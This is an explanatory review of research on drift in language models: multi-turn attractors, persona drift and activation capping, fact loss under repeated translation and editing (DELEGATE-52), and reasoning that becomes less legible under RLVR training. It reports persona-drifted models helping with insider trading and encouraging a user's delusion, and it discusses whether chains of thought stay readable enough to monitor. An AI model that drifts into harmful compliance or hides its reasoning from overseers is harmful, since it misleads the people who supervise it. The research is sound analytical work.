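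Repetition of this kind is an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4 is another example. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this state appeared in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, far more often than in the task-based tests described earlier.

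Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model arguing for and the other against. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic to compare how models talk across topics.

Debates between copies of the same model started in roughly the same region of the embedding space, but each model's debates then moved to a separate area. The same happened when the models had no side to argue. The researchers repeated some of the debates, and the repeats ended in similar places to the originals. The areas match recognisable habits, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 often commenting on the conversation itself and Grok 4.1 continuing to disagree.

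When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than their final replies when each debated a copy of itself. Some models moved toward their partners much more than others. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

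One of the paper's statistics for the separation between models is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and the researchers treat a value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that squared distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the value is above 1 whenever both groups have any spread. Two identical groups would score 2. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and half of them scored below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence for attractors.

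Even so, a debate could settle into a model's usual style and still be about the original question. Ko and Geiping compared models with one another and didn't measure how far each debate had moved from its opening topic.

Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026), in *CONVODRIFT*, separate style from meaning more directly. They used GPT-4.1-mini to generate 15,727 conversations in which a user asks for a short text, such as a tweet or an email, and then for five revisions. One user asks for a tweet about recovery as part of resilience, then a more formal version, a shorter one, a more casual one and one with a metaphor from nature. The last version compares recovery to a tree growing through the seasons.

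In a sample of these conversations, the last reply had an average cosine similarity of 0.852 to the first. Quotes and greetings changed the most (0.774) and business emails the least (0.912). The wording changed much more than the meaning. Consecutive replies shared 55% of their distinct words when the user hadn't asked for a new tone, and 37% when the user had.

Across all turns, the average similarity to the first reply was 0.890, but this is probably too high. The average covers 3,000 comparisons, which fits 500 conversations with six replies each, so it seems to include every first reply compared with itself. Without those perfect matches, it would be about 0.87. Kotalawala and colleagues also told the model to preserve the meaning throughout. The results show that a model can change its style a lot on request and stay on the subject, but they don't show how often it would lose the subject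 without that instruction.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can also fail because it settles on an answer before it has all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, each split into pieces. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until he is ready, then reveals at most one more fact in each message. In a control condition, the model gets all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

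The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Scores averaged 39% lower in the split version than with the original instruction. The bulleted list kept 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 90.2% to 64.3% on the maths problems. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, spreading an instruction over only two turns made them less reliable.

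Most of the loss came from the models becoming less consistent. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition. The score for a good attempt (the 90th percentile) fell by an average of 16%, while the gap between a good attempt and a bad one (the 10th percentile) grew by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Making their word choices less random didn't solve this.

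Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess missing details, offer a full answer too early and then stick to it. The two reasoning models tested did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which may have introduced more unsupported assumptions.

On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the bulleted list and 59.1% with the split version. When the user ended the split conversation by restating every piece in one message, the score rose to 76.6%. That message contained everything in the bulleted list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. Repeating the facts at every turn is more practical, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last, but it raised the score only to 65.3%.

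GPT-4o mini played the user in these conversations. The researchers checked several hundred by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%. Real users would probably give more than one fact at a time, but they might also leave facts out or change their minds. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, and researchers have since tried to remove the weakness through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains models on the maths version and treats the original model's score with the bulleted list as the highest score that training could restore.

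### How the choice of reference changes the result

Suppose a model says that the boy needs three hours, then learns that the snowballs melt, and still says "three hours" at the end. Comparing the embeddings of its first and last replies would show almost no drift, although comparing the last reply with the correct answer would show a failure. The method of Dongre and colleagues compares the reply with what GPT-4.1 would write after the same conversation, so the divergence would be close to zero if GPT-4.1 also said three hours.

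GPT-4.1 could well make the same mistake. When Laban and colleagues tested it, its score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths problems and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. If the reference model drifts in the same conversations as the test model, the comparison will miss some of the drift, because both models can move off the subject while the divergence between them stays constant. GPT-4.1's input includes the original goal at every turn, which should keep it closer to the task, but it also includes everything the test model has already written.

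Whether a change counts as drift also depends on the choice of reference. In both the rewriting task and CONVODRIFT, users ask for a more casual tone. Dongre and colleagues count compliance as drift because it breaks the original rules, while Kotalawala and colleagues treat it as doing what the user now wants.

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, from a NeurIPS workshop on multi-turn interactions, introduces the Intent Drift Score, which combines signals about meaning, structure and timing to track how far a conversation has moved from the user's intent. The score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift earlier than measures of word overlap. It is "prefix-monotone", which implies that it can't fall as the conversation gets longer. If so, the score could show drift levelling off but not a model returning to its task after a reminder.

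### Drift away from the assistant persona

*The Assistant Axis* measures persona drift along a direction found by comparing a model's normal replies with its replies in various roles. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, hermit and ghost. They used five different prompts for each role, giving 1,200 replies per role. After another model removed replies that were out of character, the researchers averaged the activations for the rest and, separately, for each model's normal replies. The axis is the normal average minus the average across all the roles, and the researchers measure how far each reply's activations extend in that direction.

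Pushing activations along this direction changed the model's behaviour. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still identified itself as Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. The direction therefore affects how the model presents itself and isn't just a by-product of it.

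To find out which conversations cause drift, the researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each set had 100 conversations, and they repeated the experiment with three models playing the user. The models mostly stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing conversations. They moved much further away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness, and this happened with every combination of model and simulated user.

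This movement depended mainly on what the user had just written. An embedding of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reading. If drift built up inside the model regardless of the user, the previous reading should matter more. But the user's messages are partly responses to the model, so the user and model can still lead each other further away over several turns.

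A change of subject can also reverse the drift. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading and gave unethical advice for several turns. After the user made some ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's reading returned to the normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

Distance from the assistant persona is a warning sign but not a measure of harm. The researchers had the models answer a neutral question in a role and then gave them a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the models complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, and models playing the demon complied more often.

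To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which stops the reading from falling below a set value τ. If h is the list of activations and v is the axis, scaled to a length of one, the rule is:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. Suppose τ is 5. If the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds two units of v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the average for normal assistant replies and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

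Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from prompts that tell the model to take on a harmful persona, but the evidence on drift in long conversations comes from individual cases. In one, a simulated user told Qwen that their family was worried about their ideas on AI consciousness, and Qwen called the user a pioneer. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. In another, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

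The researchers tested only open models without extended reasoning, and the commercial models that most people use may behave differently. They also reused the user's original messages in the capped conversations. Those conversations show how a capped model answers someone who is already becoming more isolated or deluded, but not whether better early answers would have changed what the person wrote later.

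## Experiments on drift over repeated rewriting and editing

A translation or a reformatted document should mean the same as the original, so the original is a fixed reference. It doesn't depend on how another model behaves or on what a user asks for later in a conversation. Repeated rewriting is therefore the cleanest test of lost meaning, provided that the comparison distinguishes lost facts from harmless changes of wording.

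### Translating out of English and back

The lorry story comes from a much larger experiment, in which Mohamed and colleagues took 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B translated each text into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the latest English version.

The researchers used five measures of textual relevance to compare each English version with the original, based on shared words, shared strings of characters or similar embeddings. To score factuality, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the atomic facts in the new version against the original and calculated the share that the original supported. A translation that left out half the story and added nothing could therefore still have a factuality score close to 1. The word-based measures are more likely to reflect such omissions.

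The choice of intermediate language made a large difference. These are the average slopes of the factuality score for the news texts:

| Intermediate language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

The slopes can't be average losses per round over all 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times. They are still useful for comparing languages. Llama's slope was 4.5 times as steep through Thai as through French.

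Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English in script, vocabulary and grammar to preserve more of a text's content. They later suggested that the amount of each language in the training data explains the differences. The Vietnamese results give some support to this second explanation, because Mistral lost facts faster through Vietnamese than through Chinese in all three sets of texts, even though Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. However, they didn't measure how much of each language the models were trained on.

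Longer chains lost facts very quickly. When the work was split at random between Llama and Mistral and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the factuality score fell to 0.054 by the tenth round, compared with 0.063 for French and Thai alone. Each round of the longer chain had five translations instead of three, so the extra loss may come from the number of translations rather than the variety of languages.

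Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both reduced the damage when Llama repeatedly translated 30 news texts. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. With French as the intermediate language, factuality at a temperature near zero dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end. The stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, preserved more of the original than a plain request to translate.

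### When rewriting settles into a loop

At a temperature near zero, a model almost always gives the same output for the same input, so once a chain of rewrites returns to an earlier sentence, it repeats from there. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, when they had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With more random token choices, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences in them did.

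A loop prevents further loss but can't restore what has already gone. Geng and colleagues use a standard inequality that helps explain why. Let X and Y be the probability distributions over versions of two different originals, and let P be the table of probabilities that the model rewrites one sentence as another. One more round turns X into XP and Y into YP, and

KL(XP ‖ YP) ≤ KL(X ‖ Y)

Rewriting can therefore make the two originals harder to tell apart, but never easier. Suppose one text mentions a car worth £50,000 and another a car worth £60,000, and the model rewrites both as "an expensive car". If the texts are otherwise identical, the model can only guess the original price in later rounds. The inequality doesn't require any loss, since a model that copied perfectly would keep the two texts distinct.

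### Losing the "may"

A rewrite can keep every fact and still change how certain the text sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that named a lung disease as one possible explanation for an abnormality. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

The researchers had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two versions sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

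Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who rated some of the same pairs agreed only loosely with one another. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings matched their average better than a typical rater's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 versus 0.34). The general direction of the shift is therefore more reliable than the rating of any one sentence.

Always choosing the most probable token made these shifts more common, although a low temperature had helped to preserve facts in translation. Both results can be right, because lower randomness removes accidental changes but also makes a model repeat its most probable wording every time, even when that wording is too confident. Prompting the model to take more care made the shifts less common but did not eliminate them.

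Readers may not notice what a text has lost. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either an original text or a version that had passed through AI systems 100 times. They found the processed versions more polished and credible, even though they conveyed the facts less well.

### DELEGATE-52: an edit and its inverse

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a paper on messages passed between AI agents, points out that most research on such chains uses translation or social content rather than task facts that a program can check. DELEGATE-52, the document-editing benchmark by Laban and colleagues, uses programs to check the results. It has 310 test environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several editing tasks and some related documents that the model doesn't need (distractors).

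One environment uses the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip works as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger and the distractors, such as the organisation's expense policy. The instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
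3. A program extracts the contents of the merged ledger and scores them against the original.
4. The merged ledger, including any errors, becomes the starting point for another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

Ten round trips make 20 interactions. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs come up more than once. When an edit would normally destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the instructions require the model to save that information in a separate file so that the edit can be undone.

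The researchers tested 19 models. On average, they lost about 50% of the content by the end. These are the scores for eight of them, with 100 for a perfect reconstruction:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
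| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten. Laban and colleagues conclude that a short test doesn't always predict how a model will do in a long one. Still, the 19 models rank in nearly the same order after two interactions as after 20 (a rank correlation of 0.97). A short test therefore gives a good idea of which models are stronger, but not of how much a document will degrade or how far apart two similar models will end up.

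Simple compounding doesn't predict the losses well either. If every round trip preserved the same share of the document as the first, Kimi K2.5 would end at about 39 and GPT 5 at about 41. Both ended higher, Kimi by a wide margin.

### How the damage happens

Average scores fall smoothly, but the scores for individual documents usually don't. A model may reproduce a document almost perfectly for several round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip account for over 80% of the total loss for every model. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had such a drop, compared with 55% of GPT 5.4's. Gemini's average loss of 19% therefore combines many documents that stayed largely intact with a smaller number that were badly damaged.

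Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice because the document gets shorter. Deletion made up at least 70% of the damage with GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only about a quarter with the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest of the Claude models' damage was content that was still there but wrong, which requires a much closer reading to find.

Python code was the clear exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling it without loss. The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a field if it reached 98% or more, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, documents with a lot of repeated structure did better than ordinary prose.

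Longer documents degraded more. In a test across five fields, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Removing the distractors from the main test raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8, although the effect was less than half a point after two interactions.

Repeating the same edit damaged documents much less than switching between edits. In a smaller set of environments, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten rounds of a single pair of edits and 66.9 when the pairs varied. This resembles the loops that Geng and colleagues found, because a model that repeats one task can settle into a stable version of the document. It also suggests that losses in the main test would have been greater if every edit had been new.

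The researchers extended some runs to 100 interactions by reusing the same edits. GPT 5.4's score fell from 79.7 after ten interactions to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100. The decline slowed but didn't stop, whereas the divergence between models in short conversations levelled off.

Giving four GPT models tools to read and write files and run Python code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. Scores fell although the models with tools could choose not to open the distractors, while models without tools had all the files in their input. The researchers suggest that the longer inputs created by tool use made the task harder. The models also often rewrote files by hand when they could have used code, and few of the tasks were simple enough for a short program to complete.

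### Why general similarity measures miss the damage

DELEGATE-52 can detect this damage because its scoring programs identify the parts of a document that matter. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). The score falls if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg or if the ingredients appear in a different order.

A general measure has trouble with both kinds of change. One that compares characters or words penalises a reordered list of ingredients even though the recipe still works, and one that uses embeddings can miss the extra butter. Asking a language model to judge by meaning doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely two documents matched, it often gave high scores to documents with serious errors.

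They tested several general measures on 9,851 reconstructed documents. GPT 5.4 agreed best with the specialised scores, with a rank correlation of 0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the variation (0.63 squared). But the full sample includes empty and badly truncated documents, which any measure can recognise. Among documents within 20% of the original length, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.47, or about 22% of the variation, and every other measure did worse. The 25% limit mentioned earlier applies only to this harder group, where users are also most likely to overlook a problem.

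These correlations show that the measures disagree, but not which one is right. The specialised programs can also miss errors, or reject a correct document because of its formatting. To check them, the researchers deleted parts of documents and made sure the scores fell at least in proportion to the amount deleted. The butter example is a more direct reason to prefer the specialised scores, because a cook would care about the quantity but not the order of the list.

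### What round trips leave out

People rarely ask for an edit and then ask for its exact reversal. Half of the 20 interactions exist only to make scoring possible, and a low score could come from errors in either the edits or the reversals. If all the errors appeared in the merge, someone who only wanted the ledger split would have received correct files.

A wrong edit can also get a perfect score. Suppose the model puts a taxi fare in the file for food but copies the entry correctly. Merging the files by date would put the fare back where it belongs, so the score would be perfect even though the split was wrong. Laban and colleagues assume that the second edit will rarely cancel errors made in the first, but sorting tasks like this one could be an exception. The score therefore measures only how well content survives the round trip, and not how well the model carried out each edit.

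A model could also get a high score by ignoring the instructions, since an unchanged document is a perfect reconstruction. To see how often this happened, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. According to its classifications, the models attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of cases and only part of it in 16.7%. The partial attempts may make the final scores too high, because a smaller edit is easier to reverse.

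The benchmark also excludes edits with many acceptable results, such as improving an essay's style. Nobody reviews the document between steps, whereas real users might catch some errors before they spread. In a follow-up published by Microsoft Research, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. They also said that their tool set-up doesn't represent commercial systems, which can reduce damage by checking their own work and using field-specific software. They gave no measurements of how much these safeguards help.

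The scores may also go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, scored 71.5. Later models may do better still, but even with a much higher average, an occasional document could be severely damaged.

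## Drift caused by further training

Further training changes the model itself, so a resulting shift in how it uses words carries over into everything it writes afterwards, whereas damage from repeated rewriting stays in the document.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* that networks first trained to write natural language can move far away from it when the reward depends only on success at a task. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* later described an example from a game for two networks. A speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, a listener tried to pick it out, and both received a reward if the choice was right. In this game, the word "tree" came to mean the ground.

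Meanings shifted even when the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. After the speaker and listener had trained together, the listener picked the right picture 96% of the time, while people reading the same captions picked it 88% of the time. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The two networks had apparently come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as the colour of the hat, and a check of grammar or truth would not have detected the change.

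In another version, the speaker generated its own descriptions, and the researchers added a penalty for KL divergence from the original captioning model. With the penalty, people's success rose from 62% to 69%, while the listener's fell from 82% to 79%. Limiting drift slightly reduced the reward but made the messages more useful to people.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. In the simplest form, an attempt receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The reasoning affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so clear and garbled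 reasoning that reach the same answer receive the same reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers trained the next version on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes their finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance.

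### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine mathematically how far this kind of training lets a model's language move. Their reference is P, the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a given prompt x. The language drift of a model π is

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

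Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists and stays fixed. They also assume that people and models give some probability to every text up to a certain length. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people write.

The first theorem shows that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. They mix this model with the starting model and let its share grow towards 100%. The reward never falls below its starting level, so the mixtures meet the paper's definition of a training run. As the share grows, the probability of ordinary human reasoning shrinks towards zero. Each tenfold fall in that probability adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) to the divergence, so the divergence can grow without limit.

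The second theorem sets a limit on drift from supervised fine-tuning. This training teaches the model to reproduce worked examples, including their reasoning, and the model's loss rises if it gives that reasoning low probability. The paper defines a run as a sequence of models whose loss never rises, so the last model can't be further from the examples, measured by KL divergence, than the first. The examples are a fixed divergence from human language, and these two facts together put a finite bound on the drift.

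The bound in the proof is finite but can be enormous. It grows with the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between how often people write a text and how often it appears in the distribution the examples come from. If people write one sentence a million times as often as it appears in that distribution, the bound is roughly a million or more. Each tenfold fall in probability adds only 2.3 to the drift, so no real model would come near the bound. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift more than a particular RLVR run.

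The contrast also depends on which parts of the output are scored in training. The first theorem covers rewards based only on the answer, so it doesn't apply if the developers add a penalty on the reasoning text, as the picture-game researchers did for descriptions.

By the third theorem, any cap on drift, however large, keeps reward below its maximum. A model earns the highest possible reward by always giving the right answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this perfect model has infinite drift. Mixing a small share of it into the best model within the cap raises the reward. No model within the cap can earn more than the best one, so the mixture must lie outside the cap.

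### When certainty counts as drift

Sullivan and Koller suggest that developers therefore can't make the reasoning of the most advanced models easier to monitor without harming performance. The theorem doesn't show this. For any prompt, the divergence splits into two parts, one for the reasoning z and one for the answer y that follows it:

KL(P(z, y) ‖ π(z, y)) = KL(P(z) ‖ π(z)) + average over z of KL(P(y | z) ‖ π(y | z))

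The second part can become infinite while the first stays at zero. Suppose that people answer a sum correctly 90% of the time and otherwise always give the same wrong answer, and that a model writes exactly the reasoning people write but answers correctly more often. Its drift is about 0.37 if it is correct 99.9% of the time, about 1.06 at 99.9999%, and infinite at 100%.

The example also shows that a cap might reduce accuracy only slightly. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.9999%, a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point, nearly triples the drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much a given cap would reduce reward on a real task.

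The paper also concedes that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argues that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so if a model writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer, the words must have changed their meaning. That is a fair point about such problems. However, a model could also write a correct argument that people rarely think of but can easily follow. The paper's definition would count this as drift because a human would be unlikely to write the argument, yet it would be good news for anyone trying to monitor the model.

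### An experiment with school maths problems

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They trained each model separately with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in total. To measure how legible the trained models' reasoning was, they gave three other small models the first 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of it, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

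The base models tended to keep writing new questions after answering, so the researchers recorded the accuracy of the first and last answers separately. Each legibility figure is the area between the RLVR and supervised curves, and a negative figure means the RLVR reasoning was harder to guess from.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
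| Untrained, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to what each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few, so they had to develop new behaviour. In their view, because training did not reward ordinary wording, the models' wording could drift as a side effect of learning that behaviour.

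The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only one model, Qwen, lacked the drift, and it differs from the other two in much more than starting ability. The comparison is also between two kinds of training, with no legibility score for the models before either. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate tidy worked solutions, so part or all of the gap could come from supervised training making the writing clearer rather than RLVR making it worse.

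The drift in the sample texts was mild. One problem asks for the price of grooming a dog after a 30% discount on $100. The answer from Llama's RLVR version begins with "the total cost of the dog is $100", applies the discount to the dog and ends with the correct $70 for the grooming. The wording is muddled in much the same way as the "tree" in the picture game, but a reader can follow it. The paper contrasts such cases with a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation organisation METR, in which the words "Ear illusions" stand alone as a sentence. Experiments on models of this size, trained on one dataset, can't establish whether the same process produces text like that.

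Sullivan and Koller also gave each model's reasoning to the other models of the same family trained the same way with different seeds. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR reasoning was again harder to guess from (−0.17 and −0.09). They conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, but reasoning that is vague to every reader would give the same result.

### Clear reasoning and accuracy

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, give better evidence on whether legibility reduces accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for its answers. A second model then answered each puzzle twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from both the reasoning and the question. If the two answers agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

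Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. The reasoning reliably became clearer only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, although one might expect the largest gains to bring the vaguest reasoning if learning something new causes drift. This doesn't refute Sullivan and Koller, because a large gain doesn't have to come from new behaviour, as their own Qwen result shows. On the tasks with the least useful reasoning, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. This suggests that reasoning can also become vague when it does little to improve the answers, because nothing then keeps it informative.

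Adding a reward for sufficiency made the reasoning clearer and left accuracy about the same. The gain in clarity remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question, which a model could otherwise have used to score well. On eight tasks with very vague reasoning, 64 worked examples before RLVR raised sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy rose too. These results don't contradict the third theorem, because it concerns the highest reward a model could ever reach, and these models were far from that maximum.

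Comparisons between finished models show a weak trade-off between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helps smaller models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small models complete partial reasoning from 12 open models. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped, while Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. The models also differ in size and training data, so the correlation can't show that accuracy itself makes reasoning harder to use.

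*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor, most consistently when the training data are varied or include practice in following instructions.

### Training on model output

A model can also drift because its training data come from other models. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model trains on text from the previous one, the tails of the original distribution, which are the rare cases, disappear. This process is called model collapse, and the drift is measured against the original data. Geng and colleagues distinguish model collapse from repeated rewriting, in which the model itself never changes.

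Chance alone can remove rare cases. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and that each new model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous model. About 37% of such samples don't mention the disease at all, whereas a subject that appears in half the documents would almost never be missing. If a model copied the frequencies in a sample without the disease, it would give the disease zero probability, and no later model could bring it back. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so in a language model mentions of the disease would become very improbable instead.

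A bell curve also narrows when it is repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from the previous fit. The standard fit to n samples gives a variance that is, on average, (n − 1)/n of the true value. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance after 200 rounds is about 13% of the original. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage in which the tails disappear and a late stage in which the output narrows to a small range. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that languages with little text online may suffer first.

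### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each round's data replace the previous data. On the internet, old text mostly remains as new text appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two situations by training small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, test error rose with each generation, and by the eighth the stories contained invented words such as "possibilitant". When new stories were added to all the earlier ones, test error stayed level or fell.

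A larger training set was only part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the data with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

A simple linear model helps to explain the difference. Call the error of the first fit 1. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount again, so the error after ten rounds is 10. If data accumulate in equal batches, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² to the error:

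1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore stays below 1.65 times its starting value, even though the original data become a tiny share of the whole. This limit doesn't depend on identifying which data are real. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after the limit, stresses that the training treats real and synthetic data alike.

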